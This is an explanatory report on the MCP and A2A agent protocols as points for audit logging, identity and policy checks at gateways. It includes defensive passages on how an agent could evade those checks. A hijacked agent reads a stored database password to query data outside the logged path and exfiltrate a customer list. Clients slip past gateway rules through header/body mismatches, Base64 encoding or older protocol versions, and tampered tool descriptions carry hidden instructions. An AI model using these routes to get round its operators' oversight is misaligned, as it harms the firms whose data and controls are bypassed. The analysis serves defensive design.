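# Agent Communication Protocols (MCP and A2A) as Points for Logging and Enforcement

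## What MCP and A2A carry, and where a check could sit

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal by calling tools or other agents. It might search a database, place an order, edit a file, or hand part of the job to a second agent. Two open standards define how to send such requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an AI application finds and calls tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent finds another, hands it a task and exchanges messages about it. If most agent activity went over these two protocols, a society might be able to log and control agents there. Whether it could depends first on what the messages contain and whose machines they pass through.

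MCP and A2A began at different companies and now belong to the same foundation. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) announced on 23 June of that year that it had taken on the project. Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025), in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, name Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as Google's partners in the project. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and the protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that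 the foundation has more than 250 members, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers. Anyone who wants to add a logging rule to either standard therefore has to persuade a foundation whose members include some of the largest sellers of agents.

Suppose firm A makes garden pumps and runs a purchasing agent, which needs 40,000 steel bolts by the end of the month. Over A2A, the agent delegates the enquiry to a sales agent run by firm B, a fastener seller, asking whether firm B can supply the bolts and at what price. To answer, the sales agent uses MCP to call a tool that searches firm B's stock database. The chain from the person at firm A who started it to the database at firm B involves two firms, two protocols and two AI models, quite possibly from different vendors.

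### One tool call over MCP

The inner hop, from the sales agent to the database, is the simpler one. The AI application is the software that runs the model and manages its connections. It contains an MCP client, which sends requests to an MCP server, the program that offers tools and carries out the requests. The application creates a separate client for each server it uses. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client for a server that the software firm Sentry operates and another for a server that reads files on the user's machine.

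The client first asks the server for a list of its tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* sets out, the reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The application gives the language model these descriptions, together with those from every other connected server. The model calls a tool indirectly, by producing the tool's name and arguments, which the application reads and the client sends to the server as a tool call. The server runs the tool and returns a result or an error, which the application adds to the model's conversation.

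Here is firm B's stock query in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, minus a couple of routine headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: query_stock

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_stock",
    "arguments": { "part": "M8 steel bolt", "quantity": 40000 },
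    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "FirmB-SalesAgent", "version": "2.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

An auditor with a copy of this message could tell that some program asked about 40,000 bolts, but identifying the program is harder. The `clientInfo` field holds whatever name the sender chose for itself, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* advises against relying on it for security decisions. The access token in the second line, a credential the server uses to determine which client may do what, is better evidence. That token is part of the HTTP request, not the MCP message inside it.

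The message also does not include the reason for the query. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the AI application, and each server receives only the context it needs. This helps privacy but makes auditing harder, because the database server would receive the same request whether the model was handling a customer's enquiry or had been hijacked by instructions hidden in a document.

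### Local servers and remote servers

Firm B can run its database server in either of two standard ways, and the choice largely determines whether an intermediary can inspect the call.

Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), short for standard input and output, defines the local arrangement. The client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes each request as a line of text to the subprocess's input, and reads the reply from its output. The messages have no HTTP headers and never cross a network, so a firewall has nothing to inspect. If the local server then queries a database elsewhere, firm B's network carries that query, but as ordinary database traffic with little to show that an agent asked for it.

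In the remote arrangement, the server is an independent program that can handle many clients, and each request goes to it as a separate HTTP message, like the one above. Such a message can pass through a gateway, a program that sits between agents and the tools or agents they contact and can record, allow, change or refuse each request. The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat part of the message so that gateways can read it with little computation. Since HTTP traffic is normally encrypted, a passive tap on the line would pick up very little, so either the client has to connect to the gateway or the gateway has to hold the keys.

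An HTTP server can also run locally, on the same machine as its client, in which case requests stay off the network. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also permits developers to write their own transports over any channel that carries messages in both directions, as long as they keep the message format and its rules. A firm can log a local server by having the client launch a small program that records each line and passes it on to the real server. But the firm must install that program on every machine where an agent runs, whereas one gateway can cover all the remote traffic that the firm sends through it.

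Credentials differ too. MCP's authorisation framework applies only to HTTP. Under the specification, a local server should take its credentials from its environment, which often means a password or key in the machine's settings. An identity provider (the service an organisation uses to sign in users and software and grant them access) may have issued that key months ago and need not be involved in the connection.

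### Handing work to another agent over A2A

The outer hop joins two organisations that may never have dealt with each other. Firm B's sales agent publishes an Agent Card, a document listing the agent's skills, address and authentication requirements. Firm B can sign the card. The purchasing agent fetches it from a standard location on firm B's website, obtains the required credential and sends a message.

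The sales agent replies by opening a task, the unit of work in A2A, with its own ID. The task moves through a fixed set of states. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine: two for active work (submitted, working), two for interruptions (input required, authorisation required), four final ones (completed, failed, cancelled, rejected) and an "unspecified" placeholder. The bolt enquiry might go from submitted to working, pause at input required because the purchasing agent left out the delivery address, resume when another message supplies it, and end at completed with a quotation attached. A task in a final state accepts no more messages.

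Firm A learns nothing more than that from the protocol. The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents cooperate on the basis of declared skills and exchanged messages, and need not share their plans, memory or tools. This protects firm B's trade secrets, but it also means that an auditor can't use the A2A record to see what the sales agent does inside firm B. The record doesn't include the stock query, and it wouldn't include a query to firm B's customer list if the agent had made one.

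A logger for A2A traffic also has to handle exchanges without a task ID, because the receiving agent may answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task. It has to read whichever of the standard's three interchangeable encodings (JSON-RPC, gRPC, and HTTP with JSON) the two agents settle on. For long jobs, firm B can push updates to a web address that firm A registered earlier. These updates arrive as new connections from outside, so a gateway that handles only firm A's outgoing requests would miss them.

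A2A also keeps identity outside the message bodies. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, guidance from before version 1.0, places it in the HTTP headers. In either protocol, a log of only the message bodies records in detail what happened but does not reliably identify who did it.

Linking the records from the two hops takes further work. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, reports builders' complaints that a single request can cross A2A, then a gateway, then MCP, with separate instrumentation at each layer. Both protocols can carry a shared trace identifier, a code that travels with a request and lets someone match the records afterwards. Passing it on is optional in MCP, and the A2A guidance only recommends it, so firm B's software can drop the identifier and still follow both specifications.

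The split between MCP for tools and A2A for agents has begun to blur. A client can't tell from an MCP tool definition whether ordinary code or another AI model does the work. Firm B could offer its whole sales agent to customers as a single MCP tool, `get_quote`, without using A2A. MCP has also gained some of A2A's features for conversation. A server can now answer a tool call with a request for more input, much like A2A's input-required state. In July 2026, the maintainers also made Tasks, a way to start a job and check on it later, an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services, which contributed Tasks, described it as support for "reliable, long-running agents". A duty to log traffic between agents would miss every agent packaged as an MCP tool if it covered only A2A.

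### Where a check could sit

"Check" here covers logging, identity and policy checks, which need different information. Logging means keeping an audit log, a record of who did what and when that someone else can examine later. (MCP's Logging feature, now deprecated, only carries a server's debugging messages to the client.) Identity means establishing which agent, which firm and ideally which person is behind a request. A policy check applies a rule to a request to decide whether it may proceed, for example that no order above €10,000 goes through without a manager's approval. Logging can happen after a request takes effect, but a policy check needs an enforcement point, which is any place where someone can refuse the request before then.

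MCP's architecture makes the AI application responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent, and its rules for tools require servers to implement access controls. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts agentgateway, an open-source gateway for routing, policy and monitoring. Firm B could therefore attach a check to the stock query in five places: the AI application, the server, the gateway, the identity provider and the network.

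| Place | Logging | Identity | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application (the sales agent's own software) | The whole conversation, including what led to the call | The user or incoming task behind the call | Refusal before anything leaves the application |
| Gateway | Requests and replies that firm B routes through it | The token or other credential on the request | Refusal or alteration of a single request |
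| MCP server in front of the database | Calls received and what the tool then did | The token, or only the local environment | Refusal, or leaving the tool off the list |
| Identity provider | Requests for access, but no individual tool calls | Issues the credentials that the other places rely on | Withholding or revoking a token |
| Network | Addresses, times and volumes; usually no contents | A machine or an address, seldom an agent | Blocking a destination |

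The AI application has the most information, but it is also the program closest to the agent, so it is the easiest place to tamper with. A block in the network is usually harder for an agent to get around, but the network carries far less information about what the agent is doing. The server can show each caller only the tools that the caller's token permits, so a sales agent without the right to change prices never receives the description of the tool that changes them.

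Firm B runs, or hires someone to run, everything in the table. Firm A has similar places on its own side of the A2A exchange, but none of them reaches firm B's database.

### What "mandatory" can mean

People who call for mandatory logging may mean that the specification should require it, that an employer should, or that the law should.

The A2A specification takes its keywords from RFC 2119, an internet-standards document in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks advice that an implementer may set aside for good reason. MCP's rules for tools state that clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, so by that definition audit logging is advice. Even a MUST binds only implementers who want to conform, and its effect depends largely on whether the other side can detect a breach. An MCP server must reject a request that lacks a protocol version, so a client that omits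 it won't work. Servers MUST also have access controls, but a server without them can still exchange valid messages. If the rule were that clients MUST keep an audit log, a breach would be just as hard to detect unless logging left some mark in the messages.

An employer's rule has more force but applies to fewer parties. Firm B can order its staff to send all agent traffic through the company gateway, discipline those who don't, and configure its network to block other routes. It has such power over firm A only through a contract.

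A legal duty to keep records could apply to both firms, and to others that have no commercial reason to keep them. Someone would still have to build the log, and a regulator or court would need to be able to find out if it was missing.

### Careless operators, hostile operators and disobedient agents

The same check can work well or fail completely depending on who is misbehaving.

Suppose a developer at firm B connects the sales agent to the stock database through a local server she found online, uses an administrator's password because it was at hand, and never turns on logging. She is careless but isn't trying to evade anything, so sensible defaults would help a lot. If the software keeps a log unless someone switches it off, and the company gateway is the easiest way to reach the database, she will probably be subject to the checks without having to think about them.

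Suppose firm B is a front whose owner uses agents to collect other companies' payment details. MCP and A2A are open standards, so this hostile operator can write his own client without anyone's permission and implement only part of either protocol. He can also run no gateway, and leave the log empty or fill it with false entries. Any place in the table that he controls therefore can't serve as a check on him. Checks can only come from parties he doesn't control: firm A, through its own gateway; a bank or cloud company whose services he needs; an outside identity provider that can revoke his tokens; or a network operator.

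In the remaining case, firm B is honest and wants the records, but its agent acts against its operator's wishes. A flaw in training or an instruction hidden in a customer's document leads the agent to copy the customer list to an outside address. Firm B's gateway and server are useful again here because the people who run them want the check to succeed, but the agent might bypass them. If the agent can run commands on its machine, and the database password is stored in that machine's environment for a local MCP server, the agent may be able to read the password and query the database directly, without sending any MCP message. Firm B's log of MCP traffic would then lack that query, even though it recorded every tool call.

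## The case for writing logging and identity into the standards

The developer at firm B who connected the sales agent to the stock database without a log broke no rule of MCP, because MCP only advises clients to keep one. One remedy is to require the log, so that software without one no longer conforms to the standard.

The main attraction of writing logging and identity into the standards is that the change would reach many developers. They seldom write a protocol from scratch, and instead install a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library that handles the messages. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) puts downloads of MCP's SDKs at more than 97 million a month, though this figure measures installations more than people. Mandatory changes can also get into these libraries quickly. The July 2026 revision of MCP required every request to carry its protocol version and the client's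 capabilities, and within days *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) reported that the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the revision. If the maintainers had also required an audit field, the SDKs could have filled it in without developers knowing it existed.

A common rule would also make records comparable. Suppose the bolts never arrive, and firms A and B disagree about what the purchasing agent asked for. If each firm uses its own log format, someone has to match firm A's entries to firm B's by hand. OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of tools for collecting traces and logs from software, already has naming conventions for MCP that firms can adopt without a mandate, but they help only if both firms adopt them.

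The longer the change is delayed, the more work it will take, because somebody would have to retrofit every server that goes into use without an audit log. Server teams that relied on MCP's old sessions now have to rewrite part of their software. The maintainers' new lifecycle policy, which Delimarsky (2026) proposed, also gives users at least a year before a deprecated feature can be removed.

### What the specifications require today

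MCP requires very little that would help an auditor. Every request must have an ID, but the client may reuse that ID once the server has answered, so it cannot serve as a permanent reference. MCP recommends but does not require that clients give their name and version, and that software communicating over HTTP follow its authorisation framework. Clients and servers may also agree on their own authorisation scheme. In A2A, signing an Agent Card is optional.

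Zheng and Zhang examined such gaps in March 2026. They extracted every clause that affects behaviour or security from the specifications of five agent protocols and labelled each one MUST, SHOULD, MAY or not specified. They found 37 such clauses in eight MCP documents. They then translated the clauses into TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system can change state. A program called a model checker tries every possible sequence of steps in a small version of the system, with two or three agents, to find any that violate a principle. Their tool, AgentConform, can replay such a sequence against real software to see whether the fault occurs there too.

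They checked eleven principles. Eight concern security:

- every agent has a verifiable identity;
- a list of capabilities is cryptographically bound to the agent that declares it;
- an agent can't delegate more authority than it has;
- outside input can't rewrite an agent's system prompt;
- sensitive operations need explicit consent;
- every operation produces an audit record;
- errors lead to refusal;
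- credentials end when the session does.

The other three require well-formed messages, a complete session lifecycle, and safety when two protocols work together. Zheng and Zhang count 33 violations across the five protocols. They class a violation as a design gap rather than a bug when the specification has no rule on the point, since no implementer has broken a rule.

| Principle | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
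| Audit | Clients SHOULD log | Not specified |
| Consent | SHOULD | Not specified |
| Credential revocation | Tokens SHOULD expire; no revocation when a session closes | Unclear |

The last cell is unclear because Zheng and Zhang describe revocation in A2A as unspecified in one passage and partially addressed in another. They also call their findings preliminary, limit them to particular versions of the specifications, and withhold details while vendors fix the faults. For MCP, the audit and consent rows still match the July 2026 text. The revocation row is out of date because MCP no longer has sessions, so the end of a session can't trigger revocation. An agent now keeps its access until its token expires or someone able to cancel the token does so.

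Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked in June whether groups of agents could make collective decisions through the existing protocols, for instance when five agents have to agree on whether a system design meets compliance rules. They compared five protocols on six dimensions:

- membership, or who joins and in what role;
- deliberation, or structured challenge and response;
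- voting;
- dissent preservation, or keeping minority views in the outcome;
- human escalation, or sending a decision to a person under set conditions;
- audit and replay.

"Supported" means that the specification defines everything a dimension needs, "Partial" that it defines some of it, and "Absent" that it contains nothing relevant. The standard for audit was high, requiring a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision exactly. MCP was rated Partial and A2A Absent. Of the other three, only ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, was rated Partial. A2A's task IDs and states would still help an investigator at firm A, even though they don't count towards its rating.

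MCP was rated Partial because its sessions kept track of a connection and its tool calls returned structured responses with metadata. A month later the maintainers removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The structured responses remain, and each must now indicate whether the call is complete or needs more input. The rating probably still holds, though with less evidence, because covering any part of the dimension is enough for Partial. Auditors lose a session ID that linked a series of calls, though servers did not have to issue one. A trace identifier can also link the calls if both sides pass it on.

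The same revision improved access control. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, by the software engineer Kapil Duraphe, was published in September 2026 by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. Duraphe credits the revision with letting companies grant and revoke agents' access through identity providers such as Okta, but he criticizes MCP for still having no built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is slightly unfair on tracing, because the revision documents where a trace identifier goes, though it doesn't require one. Firm B could therefore have proof that its sales agent was permitted to query the stock database last Tuesday, but no proof of whether it did.

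### The feature called "Logging"

MCP's Logging feature only ever carried diagnostic messages from servers, so its deprecation in July 2026 did not mean the maintainers had abandoned audit logs. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* grades these messages by severity, from "debug" to "emergency". If firm B's database went offline, for example, the server might send the sales agent's software an error naming the machine it could not reach.

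Several of the rules make these messages unsuitable as an audit log. The server must not send any unless the client's request asks for them, and even then it may choose not to. The client may discard any it receives. The messages also must not contain personal identifying information, a ban that Model Context Protocol (2025) already included before the deprecation. A log entry naming the manager who approved a large order would break that rule.

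The recommended replacements for MCP's logging feature are `stderr`, the channel where programs normally print errors, for local servers and OpenTelemetry for structured records. Both are outside the protocol, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the maintainers' guide for Python developers, states that "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." Logging stays in the specification until at least July 2027. Auditors will lose almost nothing when it is removed, but developers who set up OpenTelemetry for debugging still won't have an audit log unless they collect the right fields and keep them.

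### What a mandatory record would contain

Both protocols allow extensions, which would be the easy place to start. Kang and Diponegoro report that A2A extensions can add data, requirements, methods and task states, but they found none for governance. One of the four official examples, Traceability, supplies correlation IDs for matching events across systems but doesn't define a log. An MCP extension can't impose a duty on an unwilling party, because of a rule Van Gent (2026) cites in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, that software must behave as though an extension doesn't exist unless it has been offered. An audit extension could be a useful trial, but a mandate would have to go into the core protocol.

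For the stock query, a core requirement might have firm B's database server write something like this:

```json
{
  "recordId": "stock-000482",
  "writtenBy": "stock-server.firm-b.example",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z",
  "trace": "5c1f0e7a92b34d68a7f0c3e19b2d4f86",
  "caller": {
    "issuer": "login.firm-b.example",
    "subject": "sales-agent"
  },
  "onBehalfOf": {
    "party": "firm-a.example",
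    "a2aTask": "task-7731"
  },
  "action": "tools/call query_stock",
  "argumentsDigest": "hmac-sha256:9c41e07b...",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "outcome": "complete"
}
```

The server can already fill in most of this. It can record the time and the tool it ran, and it can take the caller's identity from the access token. A server that accepts requests without tokens would have to start requiring them or record the caller as "anonymous". A local server receives no token, so it could record only that a process on the same machine called it.

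The `onBehalfOf` field is harder because nothing in the stock query currently links it to firm A's enquiry. The sales agent's software would have to send that link in a new request field, and the database server would have to accept it without verification. But without the field, an investigator who starts from firm A's complaint has no sure way to find the database query that the enquiry caused.

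Here a digest replaces the arguments. It is a short code computed from them with a secret key. Firm B can store the arguments separately, delete them earlier, and use the digest to check whether a copy that turns up later is genuine. If the digest didn't use a secret key, an outsider could compute digests for likely part numbers and quantities until one matched. But a digest alone doesn't reveal what the agent asked for. For payments or deletions, the rule would probably have to require the arguments themselves, and someone would have to decide which tools that requirement covers.

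Each attempted call needs its own record, even if it is refused, because a run of refused calls may be the first sign of a hijacked agent. MCP requires a new request ID when a client retries a call with further input or after a broken connection. One intended order can therefore appear as two requests, and an auditor can use the shared trace identifier to see that they belong together.

MCP currently recommends logging only for the client. A mandatory rule should also cover the server, because the client can record what led to a call and the server can record what actually ran. With two records, an auditor can also notice when one is missing. Two records are less useful if both are on one laptop, since whoever controls the machine can alter both.

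The same logic applies to A2A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of records with minimum fields at each stage and one entry per handoff between agents. Firm A would write an entry when its purchasing agent sent the enquiry, and firm B would write another when its sales agent received it. Both entries would include the task ID. If the exchange never became a task, they would need the trace identifier instead.

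A protocol shouldn't set detailed rules for how long to keep records. Records of a weather lookup and a bank transfer don't need to be kept for the same length of time, and a log full of customers' data becomes a liability if it leaks. A specification could set a minimum, say six months, and leave longer periods to contracts and legal duties to keep logs.

### How a test would find a missing log

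The easiest test is whether a server enforces a required field. If `onBehalfOf` were required, as the protocol version is now, a tester could send a request without it and see whether the server refused with MCP's error code -32602. This would show that the server checks for the field, but not that it logs anything.

A tester could check the log by making ten known calls, including one that the server should refuse, one that fails and one that needs a retry, and then asking for the records. Zheng and Zhang's formal condition for audit requires at least as many audit records as messages. A server could meet that condition while logging one call twice and skipping another, so the tester has to match every record to its call and compare the fields.

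Both tests examine software before anyone relies on it, and an operator can switch the log off the next day. To catch that, the standard would have to require evidence of logging in the messages themselves, which today's logging advice does not. The server could return a receipt with each result, containing the record's ID and digest, and clients could be required to reject results without one. MCP lets third parties add metadata under their own prefix, so a group of firms could try out receipts before the maintainers agreed to a change. Firm B's server could still issue a receipt and then delete the record. Detecting that would require tamper-evident storage or a copy held by someone else.

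### A requirement without a penalty

A MUST is the highest grade of requirement in a standard, but it is doubtful how much it achieves by itself. The best evidence comes from Zheng and Zhang. MCP servers MUST sanitise tool outputs to guard against hidden instructions that could take control of the model, yet Zheng and Zhang found that the reference SDK, which other developers are meant to follow, did no sanitisation at all. Clients cannot easily notice this omission. Required fields and receipts have a better chance of spreading through a standard because the other side can check them. A retention period is unlikely to spread this way, because neither the client nor the server can see whether the other has kept its records.

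Anyone can also fork an open standard, which means copying it and changing the copy. If firm B deletes the audit code from its SDK and runs both the client and the server, the two will still work together. The fork becomes inconvenient only when firm B wants to use other companies' servers that require the audit fields, and even then its client can send invented values. A standard's force therefore depends on how many counterparties refuse non-conforming messages, and those that refuse lose business.

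A client could also quietly avoid the audit field by connecting under an earlier version of the protocol that lacks it, unless the server requires the new one. A server can do this because MCP has an error for unsupported versions, but it would then turn away every customer who hasn't upgraded.

A rule in one protocol may also push activity into another. Zheng and Zhang modelled five combinations of protocols and found violations of 20 of the 21 safety properties they checked. In one pattern, an operation that needs consent under one protocol goes through another that has no consent rule. They also point out that a bridge between two protocols falls outside the audit rules of both. Firm B's sales agent is such a bridge, since it receives a task over A2A and turns it into an MCP call. Advocates of mandatory records would have to change both standards together, which is easier now that one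 foundation hosts them. Those changes still wouldn't cover ACP-Client, a protocol between code editors and coding agents through which an agent can read and write files directly. Zheng and Zhang found that asking permission before running a tool is optional (a MAY) in that protocol.

Any penalty for a firm that breaks the rule has to come from outside the specification, from a customer who ends a contract or a regulator who enforces a law. Advocates would also need to persuade MCP's maintainers, who have lately been removing features to keep the specification small, to add a requirement that means more work for every client and server.

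## The case for a thin protocol with checks at gateways

MCP's maintainers would rather leave most of that work to others. In posts during 2026, they favour a small protocol that gives gateways enough information to act on, while firms that want logs and policy checks add their own. One advantage is that rules can change faster. Firm B can change a rule on its own gateway in an afternoon, but a change to MCP has to go through a proposal, a review and a release, and then reach every client and server. Mandatory logging would also burden people who don't need it. A student who connects a model to her own notes would have to keep the kind of audit trail a bank needs.

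### The two roadmaps of 2026

The Model Context Protocol's March 2026 roadmap post listed audit trails and gateway behaviour among the problems that companies kept running into. The maintainers put them under "enterprise readiness", one of four priorities. They deliberately left this priority vague so that the affected companies could help define it, and it had no working group yet. They expected most of the work to become extensions, since enterprise needs "shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else."

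The next roadmap came out on 22 August, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software. The announcement by Model Context Protocol lists five priorities, which include agent identity but not audit trails. Agent identity means a standard way for servers to recognise agents that act without a person at a browser. The maintainers' review of past work on enterprise readiness mostly covers authorisation, such as the extension that lets a company's identity provider control agents' access.

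The full roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has the same gap as the announcement. It lists two or three deliverables for each priority, and none is an audit trail or a standard for how gateways behave. Either could still be included, because the maintainers describe the roadmap as current thinking, invite working groups to add to it, and allow for unlisted work in the next release, due on 30 March 2027. But proposals outside the priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. Anyone who wants a standard audit trail by next spring would have to write the proposal and find a working group to back it.

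### What the July 2026 revision gave gateways

The maintainers have also changed the protocol itself in ways that help gateways. Until July, a client began with a handshake in which it gave its name, version and capabilities, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to include in later calls. When a gateway received a tool call, it needed to have stored those details from the handshake, and it had to parse the JSON body to identify the requested tool. Each request is now self-contained, so firm B can run three copies of its gateway, and any copy can examine any request without having seen earlier ones.

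Every tool call over HTTP must also have the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, so the gateway doesn't have to parse the request body. A server's developer can also expose individual arguments by marking parameters with `x-mcp-header`. Clients must then copy each marked parameter's value into a header that begins with `Mcp-Param-`. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. According to Model Context Protocol's design document for the headers, all major load balancers and nine of eleven popular rate-limiting products can act on HTTP headers. Firm B may therefore be able to enforce rules on MCP traffic with software it already owns.

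Copying a value creates a risk that the two copies differ. A client could get past the gateway by putting a harmless tool name in the header and a dangerous one in the body, which the server acts on. The revision therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two copies and reject a mismatch with error -32020.

A gateway still has to decrypt the traffic to read the headers, because HTTPS encrypts them along with the body. The headers also leave out the trace identifier, which MCP's convention puts in `_meta`, inside the body. If a gateway reads only the headers, its log lacks the identifier, and someone has to match that log to the others by time and token. Firm B therefore has to choose between checks that need little computation and records that are easy to link.

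### One rule, worked through

Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives an example of a rule a security team might request. An agent may make no more than ten `execute_sql` calls per tenant per minute, and none from the staging fleet to the region `eu-central-1`. Before July, he writes, most such rules were never written because the gateway had to extract the arguments from the request body.

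Suppose firm B now hosts stock databases for other fastener sellers, each of which is a tenant. The tool `execute_sql` runs a database query in the region that the call names. The staging fleet is the set of machines on which firm B tries out new versions of its agents, and it doesn't want half-tested agents near the live European data. The author of the tool has marked the region and the tenant as headers, so a call looks like this, again without the routine parts:

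```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: execute_sql
Mcp-Param-Tenant: northern-bolts
Mcp-Param-Region: eu-central-1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": {
      "region": "eu-central-1",
      "tenant": "northern-bolts",
      "query": "SELECT quantity FROM stock WHERE part = 'M8'"
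    }
  }
}
```

The gateway could apply the rule as follows:

```text
if the protocol version is missing or not on the accepted list: refuse

if Mcp-Method is "tools/call" and decode(Mcp-Name) is "execute_sql":
    region = decode(Mcp-Param-Region)
    tenant = the tenant that the access token belongs to
    fleet  = the fleet that the calling machine belongs to

    if region is missing: refuse
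    if decode(Mcp-Param-Tenant) is not tenant: refuse
    if fleet is "staging" and region is "eu-central-1": refuse
    if tenant has made 10 of these calls in the last 60 seconds: refuse

forward the request
```

The `decode` step is needed because HTTP headers can't safely hold every character. A client has to convert a region called "São Paulo" to Base64, which writes any text in plain letters and digits, and wrap it in a marker. Körbächer warns that a rule that compares the raw header with "São Paulo" will miss it. A client might also use this encoding to hide an ordinary name from such a rule. It could send `eu-central-1` as `=?base64?ZXUtY2VudHJhbC0x?=`, and a server that decodes the value before comparing it with the body would find that they match.

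The gateway takes the tenant from the token because anyone can put another tenant's name in a header. The design document lists spoofed tenant names as a way to evade rate limits, and requires deployments to check tenants and regions against the authenticated user's permissions. Körbächer describes the regional block as a simple header match, but the fleet is harder to establish because no MCP header identifies which fleet a request came from. Firm B has to supply that information itself, for instance by giving staging machines their own tokens or network addresses.

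If the counter for the ten-call limit resets at the start of each clock minute, an agent can make ten calls at the end of 09:14 and ten more at the start of 09:15. Counting calls over the last 60 seconds prevents this. The protocol no longer needs shared memory, but the limit does, because three copies of the gateway with separate counters would let thirty calls through. When a tool call requires more input, the client's retry is a new request, so one query can use up two of the ten calls.

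#### Why the gateway must refuse older versions

Suppose a staging agent using the November 2025 version of MCP sends a call with `us-west1` in the region header and `eu-central-1` in the body. The gateway reads the American region in the header and forwards the call. That version has no rule about comparing the header with the body, so the server runs the query in Europe. Under the July version, the server would reject the call with error -32020. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that gateways with header-based policies refuse requests that use older versions or specify no version.

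An honest client can end up on an older version too. Some clients support both the old and the new protocol and may try the new one first. If the gateway refuses the request with an HTTP 400 that contains no MCP error, the client may treat the server as an old one and retry with the old handshake. The version check catches this second attempt. Without it, refusing a request could move the client to a version that the rule can't handle.

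It is easy to leave a gap in these checks, as Körbächer's own sample configuration does. It checks the version only on the route for requests with a European region header. An older client sends no region header, so its requests take the default route and skip the check. Körbächer describes the check as illustrative, and his checklist does tell gateway teams to reject older versions or send them down a path that inspects the body, but a firm that copied only the sample would not have that safeguard.

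The arrangement relies on servers to compare headers with bodies, and the reference SDK's failure to sanitise tool outputs is a reason not to assume that they do. But this comparison is much easier to test than sanitisation, because Firm B can send each server a mismatched request and see whether it returns the right error. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a proposal to change the standard can also no longer become final until the official test suite has a matching test.

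#### What the headers leave out

The query is only in the body. If a hijacked agent replaced the harmless stock query with `SELECT * FROM customers`, the headers would be identical and the gateway would forward it. The limit of ten calls a minute doesn't restrict how much data each call returns, so a single call can copy an entire table.

Putting the query in a header wouldn't help much. Under MCP's rules for tools, developers should not expose sensitive values in headers, because intermediaries can see them, and some web servers reject headers above about 8 KB. The gateway could go back to parsing message bodies, but it would also have to interpret SQL well enough to recognise a dangerous query.

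The Model Context Protocol release post states that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the design document forbids treating header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. I think the design document is right. A header is good evidence of what the client requested if the server compares it with the body, but it is no evidence that the client is entitled to make that request.

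### Labels that a server writes about itself

A gateway could ask for a manager's approval before any tool that destroys data, if it knew which tools those were. MCP lets servers label their tools for this purpose. Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out the four labels that describe risk, all of them optional:

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
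| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but the labels are only claims by the server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, and the protocol wouldn't stop it. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust.

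Firm B can base rules on the tool labels on its own servers, since its developers wrote and reviewed them. On a stranger's server, a tool labeled "destructive" probably still deserves a warning, since few authors would gain by exaggerating the danger, but a "read-only" label shouldn't exempt a tool from any checks.

Server markings also determine which arguments clients copy into headers. If an outside server doesn't mark its region parameter, the gateway gets no region header to match against the rule for `eu-central-1`. Körbächer recommends that security staff review every such marking. He also warns that if a gateway stores tool lists to save time and an attacker tampers with a stored description, the gateway can pass hidden instructions to every client until the copy expires.

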